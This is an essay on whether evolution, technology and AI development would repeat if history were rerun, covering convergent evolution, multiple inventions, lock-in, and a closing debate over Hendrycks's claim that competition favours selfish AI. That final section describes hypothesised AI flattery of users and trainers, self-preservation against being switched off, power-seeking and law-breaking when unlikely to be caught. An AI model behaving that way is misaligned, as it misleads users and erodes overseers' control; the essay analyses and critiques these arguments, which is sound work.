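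An innovation can also evolve easily and still be unique, if the first lineage to acquire it prevents others from evolving it. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* argues that this happened with the ability to live on light. Two chemically different systems for capturing light evolved early in life's history and filled the available niches, so any later system had to compete with them. A biologist who saw only two origins in billions of years might wrongly conclude that the ability was extremely unlikely to evolve.

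Vermeij has since made a similar argument about molluscs. UC Davis describes a 2026 study in which he and Tracy Thomson catalogued 96 new traits in the fossil record, such as coiled shells. Of these, 46 appeared in the group's first 96 million years, about one every 2 million years, and the other 50 over the next 444 million, about one every 9 million. Vermeij takes this as evidence that mollusc evolution has become more predictable. But these figures count only the first appearance of each trait, and many of the traits evolved again later. If only a limited number of traits are possible, the rate of first appearances will fall as they are used up, even if nobody can predict which lineage will repeat an old trait or when.

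### Related lineages are not independent trials

Animals inherit much of the same genetic machinery, and a shared ancestor may have made the same solution easy for all of its descendants. The evolution of eyes in 49 lineages is therefore weaker evidence for inevitability than it would be if each lineage had started from scratch. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* describes 13 populations of stickleback fish whose pelvis had shrunk. Nine of them had separately lost DNA from the same 488-letter region, which switches on a gene in the developing pelvis. They could all evolve a smaller pelvis in this way because they had all inherited that region.

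We can estimate how much shared ancestry weakens the evidence. If the outcomes in any two of *n* lineages have a correlation of *r*, the lineages tell us about as much about how often a trait evolves as this number of independent trials:

**n / (1 + (n − 1)r)**

With a correlation of 0.2, 49 lineages are equivalent to 49/10.6, or about 4.6, independent trials. Even a million lineages would be equivalent to no more than 5. Nobody knows the true correlation for eyes, so these numbers only illustrate the problem.

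Selection in the wild, as in the laboratory, is less likely to produce the same result in more distant relatives, according to *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation*. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* cites a study by Conte and colleagues that supports this at the genetic level. The longer two lineages had been separate, the less often they had adapted through the same genes.

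Convergence is therefore good evidence that streamlined swimmers and light-detecting organs would evolve again if evolution restarted with animals much like those of the Burgess Shale. It is much weaker evidence about what would evolve if life started over from its origin. All living things share a genetic code and a basic cell chemistry, so we can't learn from them what would have evolved without these.

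### Why do some lineages converge more than others?

Distantly related animals sometimes use related genes to build similar organs. Vertebrates, insects and octopuses, for example, share some of the genes that control eye development. The usual explanation is that their common ancestor had a simple precursor of an eye. In the preprint *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence*, Jiang, Pennell and Sallan (2026) suggest another possible explanation, that very complex organs can be built in only a few ways.

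In their model, the activity of a set of control genes determines an organism's traits. Suppose two genes have activities *x* and *y*, one trait equals *x* + *y*, and selection favours a value of 10 for that trait. Activities of 6 and 4 would work, but so would 1 and 9. If selection also favours a value of 2 for a second trait, *x* − *y*, only 6 and 4 will work. Each extra trait adds an equation, which narrows the range of gene activities that work.

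Jiang and colleagues simulated lineages with 50 control genes and varied the number of traits under selection, using 20 lineages in each run. When the lineages started from different patterns of gene activity, they generally ended up more alike when selection acted on more traits. When they all started from the same pattern, their differences first grew and then shrank as the number of selected traits increased. Lineages that had to change only a few traits stayed close to their common ancestor, those that had to change an intermediate number spread out among many solutions, and those that had to change the most moved far from the ancestor but towards the same solution.

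The effect was weaker when mutations could also alter what each control gene did, which opened up more ways to build the same organ. If selection favours the same complex organ in two lineages, the model gives a reason to expect similar gene activity. But the researchers set the same target for every lineage, so the model can't show how often selection will favour that organ, which is the most important question for a replay. All the lineages also had the same 50 genes, so they were not fully independent.

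Tobler, Greenway and Kelley (2026), in *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression of extremophile fishes*, looked for the causes of convergence in nature. Several groups of livebearing fish have colonised springs full of hydrogen sulphide, a gas that poisons most animals. The team compared ten such lineages, which span about 40 million years of evolution, with ten close relatives from ordinary water nearby. They measured the activity of 11,390 genes in gill samples from 118 fish. For each of the 45 pairs of sulphide-spring lineages, they counted the genes whose activity had shifted in both.

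The counts ranged from 0 to 412. To find out why, the team measured the temperature, acidity, oxygen, sulphide and conductivity of each spring, and added 19 measures of the local climate. Fish from more similar springs had converged more. With the predictors on a common scale, the estimated effect of environmental difference was −0.34 (95% interval −0.51 to −0.17). The estimate for evolutionary distance was 0.13 (95% interval −0.22 to 0.44), so the study found no evidence that close relatives converged more than distant ones.

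A failure to converge is evidence of contingency only if the selection pressures were the same. Biologists had classed all of these places simply as sulphide springs, so someone who saw two lineages respond differently might have attributed it to chance, even though the springs themselves differed.

The result may not apply widely. Sulphide disrupts a system for producing energy that nearly all animals share, so even distantly related fish had much the same system to adjust. The study is also correlational, covers only gills, and cannot fully separate inherited changes from each fish's direct response to the water. Three of the lineages live in the same spring and have similar gene activity, but earlier work found little sign that the same parts of their genomes had changed.

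### Intelligence as the hard case

Powell (2020), in *Contingency and Convergence*, defends part of Gould's position but argues that cognition may be an exception. Complex minds have evolved in lineages as distant as mammals and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was probably a tiny marine worm. Powell concludes that many of the abilities behind human thought are likely to be common wherever complex animals evolve. But he considers the abilities that let people build on the knowledge of earlier generations to be contingent and probably very rare.

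How unusual humans seem again depends on how we define intelligence. Mills and colleagues note that crows use tools, that wolves and monkeys follow another animal's gaze, and that octopuses solve problems. Intelligence has evolved many times if it means such abilities, but we know of only one species that can build a radio telescope. Other human-like species may have been on the way to developing that ability, and biologists still debate whether our ancestors drove the Neanderthals to extinction.

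We also can't treat that one case as an ordinary observation. Whether intelligent life arises on half of all habitable planets or on one in a trillion, every intelligent species will find that intelligence arose on its own planet. We can therefore infer from our existence that intelligence is possible, but very little about how likely it was.

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of our arrival that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star's lifetime allows. The Earth is about 5 billion years old, and the Sun's stable lifetime is about 10 billion years. Evolution and the burning of stars have no obvious connection, so the typical time needed to evolve intelligence could be much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, much longer, or about the same. If it were much shorter, we should have appeared when the Earth was much younger. Carter thought that an approximate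 match would be an unlikely coincidence, so he concluded that the typical time is much longer. By this argument, intelligence never arises on nearly all planets, and when it does arise, it is often late in the star's stable lifetime.

Carter attributed the difficulty to a small number of "hard steps", each of which is essential and normally takes longer than the time available. Suppose that one such step takes 1,000 billion years on average. It has about a 1% chance of happening within 10 billion years, and if it does happen, it is about equally likely to happen at any time in that period. With *n* hard steps in sequence, the chance of completing all of them by time *t* is proportional to *tⁿ*. If the habitable period lasts for a time *T*, then among the planets that succeed, the share that have finished by time *t* is:

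**(t/T)ⁿ**

The average finishing time is *n*/(*n* + 1) of the habitable period.

| Hard steps | Average finishing time, as a share of the habitable period | Successes in the first half of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 83% | 3% |

Carter estimated one or two hard steps because humans seemed to have arrived about halfway through Earth's habitable period. Later models suggest Earth will become uninhabitable, at least for land plants, in about 1 to 1.9 billion years. Humans would then have arrived 70 to 80% of the way through, which corresponds to an average of about two to four steps. Other writers have proposed longer lists. The most popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans.

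### Was the Earth ready any earlier?

Carter ruled out a short typical time for intelligent life to evolve because he found it hard to think of a reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed. Mills and colleagues reply that the Earth was unfit for humans during most of its history. Judging from the highest villages, people need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level to settle long-term, and the atmosphere has reliably had that much only for about the last 400 million years, or 9% of the planet's history. Complex cells and animals also need some oxygen, and there was probably too little for either during the first half of that history.

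On this view, each innovation may have been likely once conditions allowed it, and it took a long time to appear because those conditions were slow to develop. The five candidates may look unique only because extinction removed other examples or because the first success prevented later ones. Life may have prevented later origins of life by producing the oxygen that destroyed the chemical conditions in which it began.

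The authors do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and the dates fit it fairly well. Hard steps should be spread roughly evenly over the available time. The gaps between the five candidate steps average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. But slow changes in the environment could produce similar gaps.

The oxygen argument does weaken the case for several hard steps late in the sequence. Suppose the period in which humans could live began 400 million years ago and will last another billion years. That would put our appearance about 29% of the way through it. If one hard step had to happen within that period, 29% of the planets that completed it in time would have done so as early as Earth did. If three had to happen, only about 2% would have finished that early (0.29³).

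This calculation does not cover steps that came before the air was breathable. The oxygen came from photosynthesis, which may itself have been one of the hard steps. If so, most planets with simple life would never acquire an atmosphere like ours, however quickly intelligence might evolve in one. Mills and colleagues also do not explain why oxygen took a large part of the Earth's habitable period to build up. If it usually takes that long, they have accepted the approximate match between biological and stellar time that Carter considered an unlikely coincidence. If it usually takes much longer, the Earth was lucky, and intelligence could be rare even if no step in evolution itself is improbable.

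## Would technology take the same course if its history were rerun?

Machines change from one generation to the next, and writers have compared this change with evolution since soon after Darwin published his theory. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Butler had obtained a copy of *On the Origin of Species* shortly after arriving in the colony, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*. In the letter he traced machines back to primitive forms such as the lever, the wedge and the pulley. He thought people were breeding their own successors and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to us.

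The Polish writer Stanisław Lem compared technology with biological evolution in two books published in 1964. In the non-fiction *Summa Technologiae*, he noted similarities between their histories. The first cars, for example, copied horse-drawn carriages much as the first amphibians resembled fish. *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* explains that he also saw a difference. Because evolution produced human intelligence blindly, by eliminating failures, he thought engineers might imitate the process or improve on it.

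In Lem's novel *The Invincible*, machines evolve without engineers. A spaceship's crew lands on a planet where robots, apparently left behind by an alien civilisation, have competed for ages. The winners are swarms of tiny metal "flies", each capable of only very simple behaviour. Together they disable cleverer machines and animals with electromagnetic fields, but are too simple to be harmed themselves. *'The Invincible' by Stanisław Lem* (2019), a reader's review, points out that the fittest machines turned out to be the less intelligent ones.

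Butler and Lem both imagined machines evolving under selection, with nearly opposite outcomes. Neither outcome is evidence about real machines, but the contrast shows that knowing technology evolves isn't enough to predict its course. We also need to know how often its history has repeated itself.

### Inventions with several inventors

People often invent the same thing at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both applied to patent the telephone on 14 February 1876, and Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle developed jet engines separately in the 1930s. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries with more than one independent inventor. They argued that an invention becomes inevitable once the things it depends on exist. For example, once there were railways and electric motors, someone would build an electric railway,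 and at least six people claimed to have done so.

According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, proposing that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples (made independently by more than one person), so the ones made only once need explaining. Many scientists drop a project when they hear that someone else has finished it, which hides what would have been a second discovery.

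In *Convergence*, a chapter of *What Technology Wants*, Kevin Kelly (2010) concludes that if history were rerun, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order. He limits this claim to general ideas. At least 23 people invented incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison, using filaments of different shapes and materials, so Kelly considers the electric light bulb inevitable but not Edison's version of it. The inventor Danny Hillis gave Kelly a rough estimate that for every 10,000 people who think of a possibility, about 1,000 imagine how to achieve it, 100 work out the details, 10 build a working device, and one persuades the world to adopt it.

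Technology may also repeat itself more than evolution would, because inventors look for solutions to problems they know about, and many of them work on the same problems. Mutations arise whether or not they would be useful.

However, a list of inventions that several people made can't tell us how many possible inventions nobody made. Kelly describes work by the psychologist Dean Simonton, who combined several such lists into 1,546 cases. The number of cases with two, three, four or more inventors followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern produced by rare, independent events. Suppose that each possible invention has one independent inventor on average. A Poisson distribution then implies that:

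- 26% of possible inventions have two or more inventors
- 37% have exactly one
- 37% have none

A historian in that world could compile a long list of inventions made independently by more than one person, even though more than a third of possible inventions were never made. For fewer than 2% to be missed, possible inventions would need an average of about four inventors each.

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, accepted that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, and that nobody knows how many people must work on a problem to make a solution likely. If each person has a 5% chance of solving a problem in any year, 20 people will take about 1.6 years on average, and removing any one of them makes almost no difference. One person working alone will take 20 years on average, and without that person the problem is never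 solved.

### Did the inventors start from the same knowledge?

Inventors who never met may still have read the same books. Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection separately, but both had first read Thomas Malthus on population. Merton wrote that scientists who make the same discovery are "responding to much the same social and intellectual forces". Their discoveries are therefore not independent trials of history, even if neither copied the other, just as lineages with a common ancestor are not independent trials of evolution.

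Kelly's best modern example has this weakness. During the Second World War, seven teams separated by secrecy were trying to harness nuclear energy, and six of them found the same formula for working out whether a chain reaction would sustain itself. But all seven had started from decades of shared physics and from the discovery of nuclear fission, which German chemists published in January 1939. The six discoveries are therefore good evidence about what would happen if we reran history from 1939, but little evidence about a rerun from 1439. For the same reason, restarting Lenski's bacteria from a late sample, after they had become more likely to evolve citrate use, could not show how the ancestor would evolve.

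Societies that had little contact with each other are a better test of what would happen if history restarted from an earlier point. Kelly used archaeologist John Troeng's list of 53 prehistoric innovations that appeared in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in east Asia and Australia. Twenty-two of them also appeared in the Americas. Kelly compared the order in which they appeared in each region, using a score that is 1 when the orders are identical. The score was 0.93 for the first three regions and 0.85 for all four.

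These scores probably overstate how repeatable the order is. Part of the order is logically necessary, since nobody can weave cloth before making thread. The list also leaves out innovations that appeared in only one region, which would count against inevitability. The regions were not always isolated, either. By Kelly's dates, people could walk from Asia to the Americas until about 10,000 BC, and they could have brought any skill developed before then. Hunter-gatherers around North America's Great Lakes also hammered natural copper into tools thousands of years before anyone there made pots, which contradicts Kelly's claim that metalwork always follows pottery.

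Farming is stronger evidence because it began after that land route had closed. Kelly reports a consensus that people invented it about six times. Wheat, rice and maize were first grown in different places, and the first maize growers had no contact with the first wheat growers. But these early farmers were all human, shared a set of older skills and lived in a warming climate, so this is evidence that humans in such conditions tend to take up farming, but not that any intelligent species would.

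### How a small lead can grow

Even if all societies were bound to invent the same technologies, they might not adopt the same ones. Some technologies become more useful as more people use them. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. *Path dependence*, an economic history article, gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. A gauge is more useful to a railway when more of its connecting lines use it. An early lead can then attract further users, so the outcome may depend on who happened to choose first, which economists call path dependence.

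The simplest model of a lead that feeds on itself is the Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue. We draw a ball at random and put it back with another of the same colour, then repeat. After two draws, the urn contains four balls:

| Draws | Probability | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Red, red | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 | 3 red, 1 blue |
| Red then blue, or blue then red | (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 1/3) = 1/3 | 2 red, 2 blue |
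| Blue, blue | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 | 1 red, 3 blue |

The three possible compositions are equally likely. More generally, after *n* draws each of the *n* + 1 possible compositions has a probability of 1/(*n* + 1). The share of red balls gradually settles, because once there are 100 balls, one more can't change it by even a percentage point. But it can settle anywhere between 0 and 100%, and every value is equally likely. Early draws matter most. If the first ball drawn is red, red has a 75% chance of ending up in the majority.

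Neither colour ever takes over completely in this urn. If red settles at 30%, about 30% of later draws will be red, so its share stays the same. Under lock-in, however, the leader attracts more than its share of newcomers until it attracts all of them. The economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) showed how this could happen.

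In Arthur's model, two equally common types of buyer arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies, A and B. Suppose the first type gets a value of 10 from A and 8 from B, while the second gets 8 from A and 10 from B. Each earlier buyer of a technology raises its value by 0.1 for everyone. At first, each type buys its favourite. But if A ever gets more than 20 buyers ahead, its lead adds more than 2 to its relative value, so even buyers who would otherwise prefer B choose A. Everyone buys A from then on, because each purchase extends its lead.

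One technology is certain to get that far ahead eventually, which takes an average of 21², or 441, buyers. If it takes exactly 441, the winner has 231 of them, only 52% of the market. A would win half of all reruns, and B would win the rest.

A technology that is better on average can also lose. If A's value rises by 1 for both types, the second type still prefers B, by 10 to 9, but A is now worth 10 on average and B 9. A needs a lead of 11 to lock in, while B needs 31. The chance that A wins is 31/(31 + 11), or about 74%, so everyone ends up with B in about a quarter of reruns. Similarly, 40 out of 100 populations reached the lower peak in the two-site fitness landscape.

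Lock-in is more predictable than the urn, because we can be sure that one technology will dominate in Arthur's model, even though we can't say which. In the urn, we can't even say whether one colour will dominate. Lock-in also depends on increasing returns. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes a version in which returns can diminish. When they do, each new user makes a technology less attractive, and the market stays divided for much the same reason that striped and plain stick insects persist together.

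### Is the keyboard an example?

In 1985 the economic historian Paul David proposed the QWERTY keyboard as a real case of lock-in. Its designers arranged the keys in the 1870s, partly to stop the typewriter's metal arms from jamming. As more typists learned the layout, more employers bought machines that used it, which gave new typists a reason to learn it too. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments suggesting that retraining typists to use it would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work, yet almost nobody switched. IIASA, the Austrian research institute that published the first version of Arthur's paper, also describes QWERTY as dominating the market even though it isn't the most efficient layout.

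The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in 1990, arguing that the Navy experiments were poorly designed and that Dvorak himself may have been involved in running them. In a 1956 study for the US government, ten typists who switched to Dvorak's layout needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. When they continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists, the QWERTY typists improved more. Liebowitz and Margolis also cited ergonomic research that found little or no advantage for Dvorak's layout.

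I think they showed that QWERTY is poor evidence that markets get stuck with bad products. But a good product can also succeed by accident. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to arrange 26 letters, and many of them must be about as good as QWERTY. If these layouts hardly differ in speed, speed gives us little reason to expect QWERTY to win again. A rerun would probably still give all keyboards in the same country nearly the same layout, but with the letters in a different order from today's.

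The French and German keyboard layouts, AZERTY and QWERTZ, are modified versions of QWERTY, so they aren't independent reruns of its history. Because no country developed the typewriter in isolation, the real history of keyboards can't show how much of the outcome was chance.

### Eight parallel music markets

Kelly thinks even the idea behind Harry Potter was inevitable, because several earlier authors had written about boy wizards, including one who travels with an owl and another at a school of magic. None of those books sold nearly as well. Eight publishers had rejected J. K. Rowling's book, which is a reason to doubt that it succeeded simply because it was better. Salganik and Watts (2009) point out in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* that the way to find out how much luck was involved would be to rerun history several times and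 see whether the book always became a hit.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, ran copies of the same music market in parallel. They built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download any they liked. The site randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine groups. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The other eight, called worlds, also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, so the design resembles Lenski's twelve flasks.

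The team ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the independent group. In the first experiment, each visitor saw the songs in a random order on a grid. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity harder to ignore.

To measure unpredictability, the researchers took the difference between a song's market share in one world and in another, then averaged this over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs. Some difference would arise even if nobody influenced anyone else, since the second experiment had only about 21 downloads per song in each world. The researchers therefore split the independent group at random into two halves of about 700 people and compared them, and did this 1,000 times. In both experiments, the worlds differed significantly more than the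 halves did. The gap between popular and unpopular songs was also wider in all eight worlds than in the independent group. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, when people saw the songs ranked.

Quality still mattered. The researchers measured it by a song's share of downloads in the independent group, and found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

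By the end, inequality and unpredictability had largely stopped changing, and no song had taken over a whole market. This looks more like the urn, in which shares settle at different values, than like Arthur's lock-in. People can enjoy a song that few others have heard, but a railway with an unusual gauge can't easily exchange trains with its neighbours.

A third experiment, with 2,930 people from a different population, gave similar results. In *Leading the Herd astray*, a separate study with 12,207 participants, the researchers reversed the download counts so that unpopular songs appeared popular. For most songs the false popularity became real, though the best songs eventually recovered.

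These experiments are the clearest evidence that people can make different choices when the same history is repeated. But each visitor took part only once, and the whole market lasted about ten to twelve weeks. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, which have advertisements and critics. However, listeners can't measure a song's quality the way engineers can measure an engine's fuel consumption, so technologies that differ greatly in performance should be more predictable than songs. The experiments also started with a fixed set of songs, so they reran people's choices among existing products but not the invention of new ones.

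### What would probably come back

Broad functions seem the most likely to recur, especially those that many people want and that can be provided in several ways, such as farming and electric light. Physical limits would also be the same in any rerun. For example, an engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and releases it at 300 kelvin can turn at most half of that heat into work (1 − 300/600). If such limits leave only a few workable designs, even the details may recur. According to Kelly, hunters in the Amazon and Borneo separately developed blowguns with poisoned, padded darts, and both groups hold the pipe with their hands close to the mouth.

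Standards are much less repeatable, because their value comes mostly from agreement. Rails are 1,435 mm apart in most of Europe, 1,520 mm in Russia and 1,600 mm in Ireland, and trains run well on all three. In a rerun, we could expect neighbouring railways to settle on a common gauge, but we couldn't predict its width.

Some designs are more likely to recur than others. According to the blog (Roughly) Daily, Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959. Kilby joined the components with fine wires, while Noyce laid metal connections directly onto the chip, which was easier to mass-produce. In most reruns, manufacturers would probably adopt something like Noyce's design, whichever came first. When no design is clearly better, the winner is more likely to depend on chance.

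The timing of discoveries can vary by decades. Biologists ignored Gregor Mendel's 1865 work on heredity until 1900, when three of them rediscovered it within a short time of each other. Einstein's biographer Walter Isaacson thinks that, without Einstein, relativity would have taken at least another ten years.

The uses people find for an invention may be even harder to predict. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay animals, but there is no evidence that anyone there built a cart, perhaps because they had no large animals to pull one. Six wartime teams found the formula for a nuclear chain reaction. Four treated it as theory, two used it in their experiments, and one of those two built the bomb. A physicist in 1939 might have been confident that someone would soon find the formula, but could not have known which country would use it or what for.

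## Does competition among AI systems let us predict what they will become?

People have often invented the same thing independently, but that doesn't tell us how a technology will behave once many versions of it compete. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition lets us predict some basic traits of future AI systems, even though we don't know how those systems will work. He points out that people predicted eclipses before they fully understood gravity, and worked out the theory of evolution long before they knew about DNA.

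Hendrycks predicts that the most influential AI systems will be selfish, because natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and tends to produce selfish behaviour. He calls behaviour selfish when it spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system has any intentions. Male lions are selfish in this sense when they kill cubs fathered by other males. The mother is then ready to mate again sooner, so genes for killing cubs spread.

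### Three conditions for natural selection

Hendrycks argues that natural selection applies to AI because AI systems meet the three conditions that the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: variation, heredity and differences in fitness. None of these conditions requires genes, so they can apply to anything that people or machines copy. AI systems vary because companies, armies and private users want them for different purposes. New systems resemble old ones because developers modify existing models, and even a model trained from scratch usually reuses earlier designs and data. Fitness differs because some systems attract more users and more imitators.

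Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example of the same process. Google's Chrome spread as it added features that users liked, while Microsoft's Internet Explorer lost users because it was slow and often failed to display pages properly. Microsoft eventually abandoned it for a new browser that shares Chrome's underlying technology.

AI development does seem to meet all three conditions, but they guarantee only that selection will occur, not which traits it will favour. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general mathematical description of evolution, makes this clear. It gives the change in the average of a trait *z* from one generation to the next:

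**Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄**

Here *w* is the number of successors each individual leaves, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. The first term measures selection, through the covariance between the trait and the number of successors. The second measures how much successors differ from the individuals they came from.

Suppose two AI assistants have equal numbers of copies in use. When a user says something false, one agrees 60% of the time and the other 40%, so the average is 50%. If users like agreement, next year there might be 20% more copies of the first assistant and 20% fewer of the second. The average would rise to (1.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40)/2, or 52%. Lewontin's conditions would also hold if users preferred honest correction and the changes were reversed, but the average would then fall to 48%.

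Now suppose users like agreement, but the developers train every new version to agree 10 percentage points less often. The second term is then −10, which outweighs the +2 from selection, and the average falls to 42%. The second term is often small in animals and plants, because mutations don't occur in order to move a trait in a particular direction, but in engineering it can be larger than the selection term.

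### Why would selection favour selfish systems?

Hendrycks therefore needs a reason to think that selfish systems will leave more successors. He expects companies to hand more and more work to AI because it is cheaper and faster than people. At first, employees will check the results carefully. After months without a serious mistake, managers will drop the checks to save money, then give the systems vaguer goals and access to bank accounts. Companies that refuse will lose business to competitors.

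Some companies will also impose weaker rules on their systems. An AI system told "don't get caught breaking the law" has every option a law-abiding one has, plus some illegal ones, so Hendrycks expects it to do better overall.

How much a company gains by breaking the law depends on enforcement. Suppose an offence earns a company £1 million and carries a £20 million fine. If regulators catch 2% of offenders, the expected fine is £400,000, so the offence is profitable. If they catch 10%, the expected fine rises to £2 million, which is more than the company earns from the offence. Governments can therefore change the selection pressure that Hendrycks describes by catching more offenders.

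He names several other traits that could help a system spread. One is appearing useful, which can win customers as effectively as being useful. People who train AI systems reward answers they believe are true, so a system may learn to tell them what they already think. Another is self-preservation. Of two otherwise similar systems, a company is more likely to keep the one it has built into its daily operations and can't easily switch off. A third is gaining power and resources, which would help a system achieve its owner's goals and so encourage the owner to keep using it.

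Hendrycks supports the claim that competition already makes AI less safe by comparing Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, with later systems. Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, have acquired abilities that their developers didn't plan or foresee. The comparison is good evidence that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that the systems became more selfish, which is a separate trait.

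### Why cooperation might fail

Natural selection can also produce cooperation. Vampire bats, for example, share blood with members of their group that have failed to feed. Hendrycks argues that the main ways cooperation evolves would not lead AI systems to cooperate with humans.

Reciprocity works when the individual that receives help can return it, directly or by improving the helper's reputation. Humans could reward AI systems this way as long as we have something to offer them. Hendrycks thinks that once the systems far surpass us, they would gain as little from cooperating with us as we do from cooperating with ravens.

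Kin selection favours helping relatives, because relatives are likely to carry the same genes. In its simplest form, a gene for helping spreads when:

**r × b > c**

Here *r* is the relatedness between the two individuals, *b* the benefit to the recipient and *c* the cost to the helper. Full sisters have a relatedness of a half, so kin selection favours helping a sister only if she gains more than twice what the helper loses. Between an AI system and a human, *r* is effectively zero, so kin selection would not favour helping the human, however large the benefit. Two copies of the same AI system would have an *r* close to 1, so it would favour cooperation among copies.

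Selection between groups can favour groups whose members cooperate, but humans would benefit only if groups that included them did better than groups made up entirely of AI systems. Hendrycks also doubts that more intelligent systems would automatically be more moral. Greater intelligence would protect us only if reason could discover moral truths, those truths were good for humans, and the systems acted on them.

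These arguments are persuasive for AI systems whose reproduction depends on how well they serve themselves. They are much weaker if people decide which systems to copy, because pleasing people then increases a system's fitness. Breeders have made many dogs friendly even though dogs are not related to them. Hendrycks puts more hope in good incentives, internal constraints that would act like a conscience, and institutions that control AI systems. He also accepts that global coordination could limit the competition his argument depends on.

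### Is AI development Darwinian enough?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that we should therefore expect them to become selfish. They use Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, which places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Its dimensions include how accurately individuals reproduce, how smooth the fitness landscape is, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Some populations are textbook cases of natural selection. Others barely qualify, such as most computer viruses, which copy themselves but don't mutate, and empires, which grow at different rates but have no clear offspring.

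AI development differs from the textbook case of natural selection partly because developers borrow from each other. Most animals inherit their genes only from their parents, whereas an AI company can adopt a rival's idea within months, especially if the rival publishes its work. This weakens selection between lineages, because a method that gives one company an advantage stops doing so once every competitor uses it.

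Developers can also make large changes in a single step. In the two-site landscape described earlier, a population at the lower peak, aB, had to pass through a less fit genotype to reach Ab. An engineer who understood the landscape could build Ab directly. AI systems may therefore escape some of the lower peaks that trap living populations, but they may also change too abruptly for anyone to predict them by extrapolating a gradual trend.

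We can't predict from either difference whether AI systems will become more or less selfish. Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important difference. People can use it both to produce new variants and to choose between them, and Boudry and Friederich think the choice matters more. Even if developers changed their models at random, the models that multiplied would be the ones people wanted to keep.

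### AI systems as domesticated animals

Boudry and Friederich suggest domestication as a better model. They write that a population is usually considered domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Many breeds of dog have become gentle and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Dogs met the same three conditions as lions, since they varied, inherited their differences, and left different numbers of offspring, but the result was nearly the opposite.

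Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". He uses Lewontin's broad definition, which covers dog breeding, to show that natural selection applies to AI. But his evidence that natural selection produces selfishness comes mostly from wild animals, whose reproduction nobody controls. In an appendix, Hendrycks says he ignores the distinction between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but argue that it greatly affects which traits evolve.

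This is a strong objection. Before we can predict that AI systems will be selfish, we need evidence about what the people who choose between them will reward, and the argument doesn't provide any.

Boudry and Friederich emphasise that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. Domestication also doesn't always involve a breeder with a plan. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) write that domestic species have emerged from various relationships, not only from human control. Most house cats, for example, choose their own mates. When people changed a breed just by keeping the animals they liked best, Darwin called it "unconscious selection". Customers choosing between AI assistants may be more like these people than like a breeder with a particular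 goal.

Competition could then produce an evolutionary future, one that nobody would have chosen. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition doesn't always make technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they consider unsafe and regulators set strict standards. After terrorists bombed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, legal settlements over the airline's security failures contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become one of the safest energy sources by deaths per unit of energy, though critics had expected competition to erode its safety standards.

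These examples disprove any general rule that competition favours unsafe products, but both industries have strict regulation and accidents that are hard to hide. Selection won't remove a harmful trait that the people selecting can't detect. If an AI assistant flatters its users, for example, they may never realise that it has misled them. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI will be harder to regulate because it has so many uses and because even its developers don't fully understand how it works. They compare those developers to early plant breeders, who knew nothing about genes and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident.

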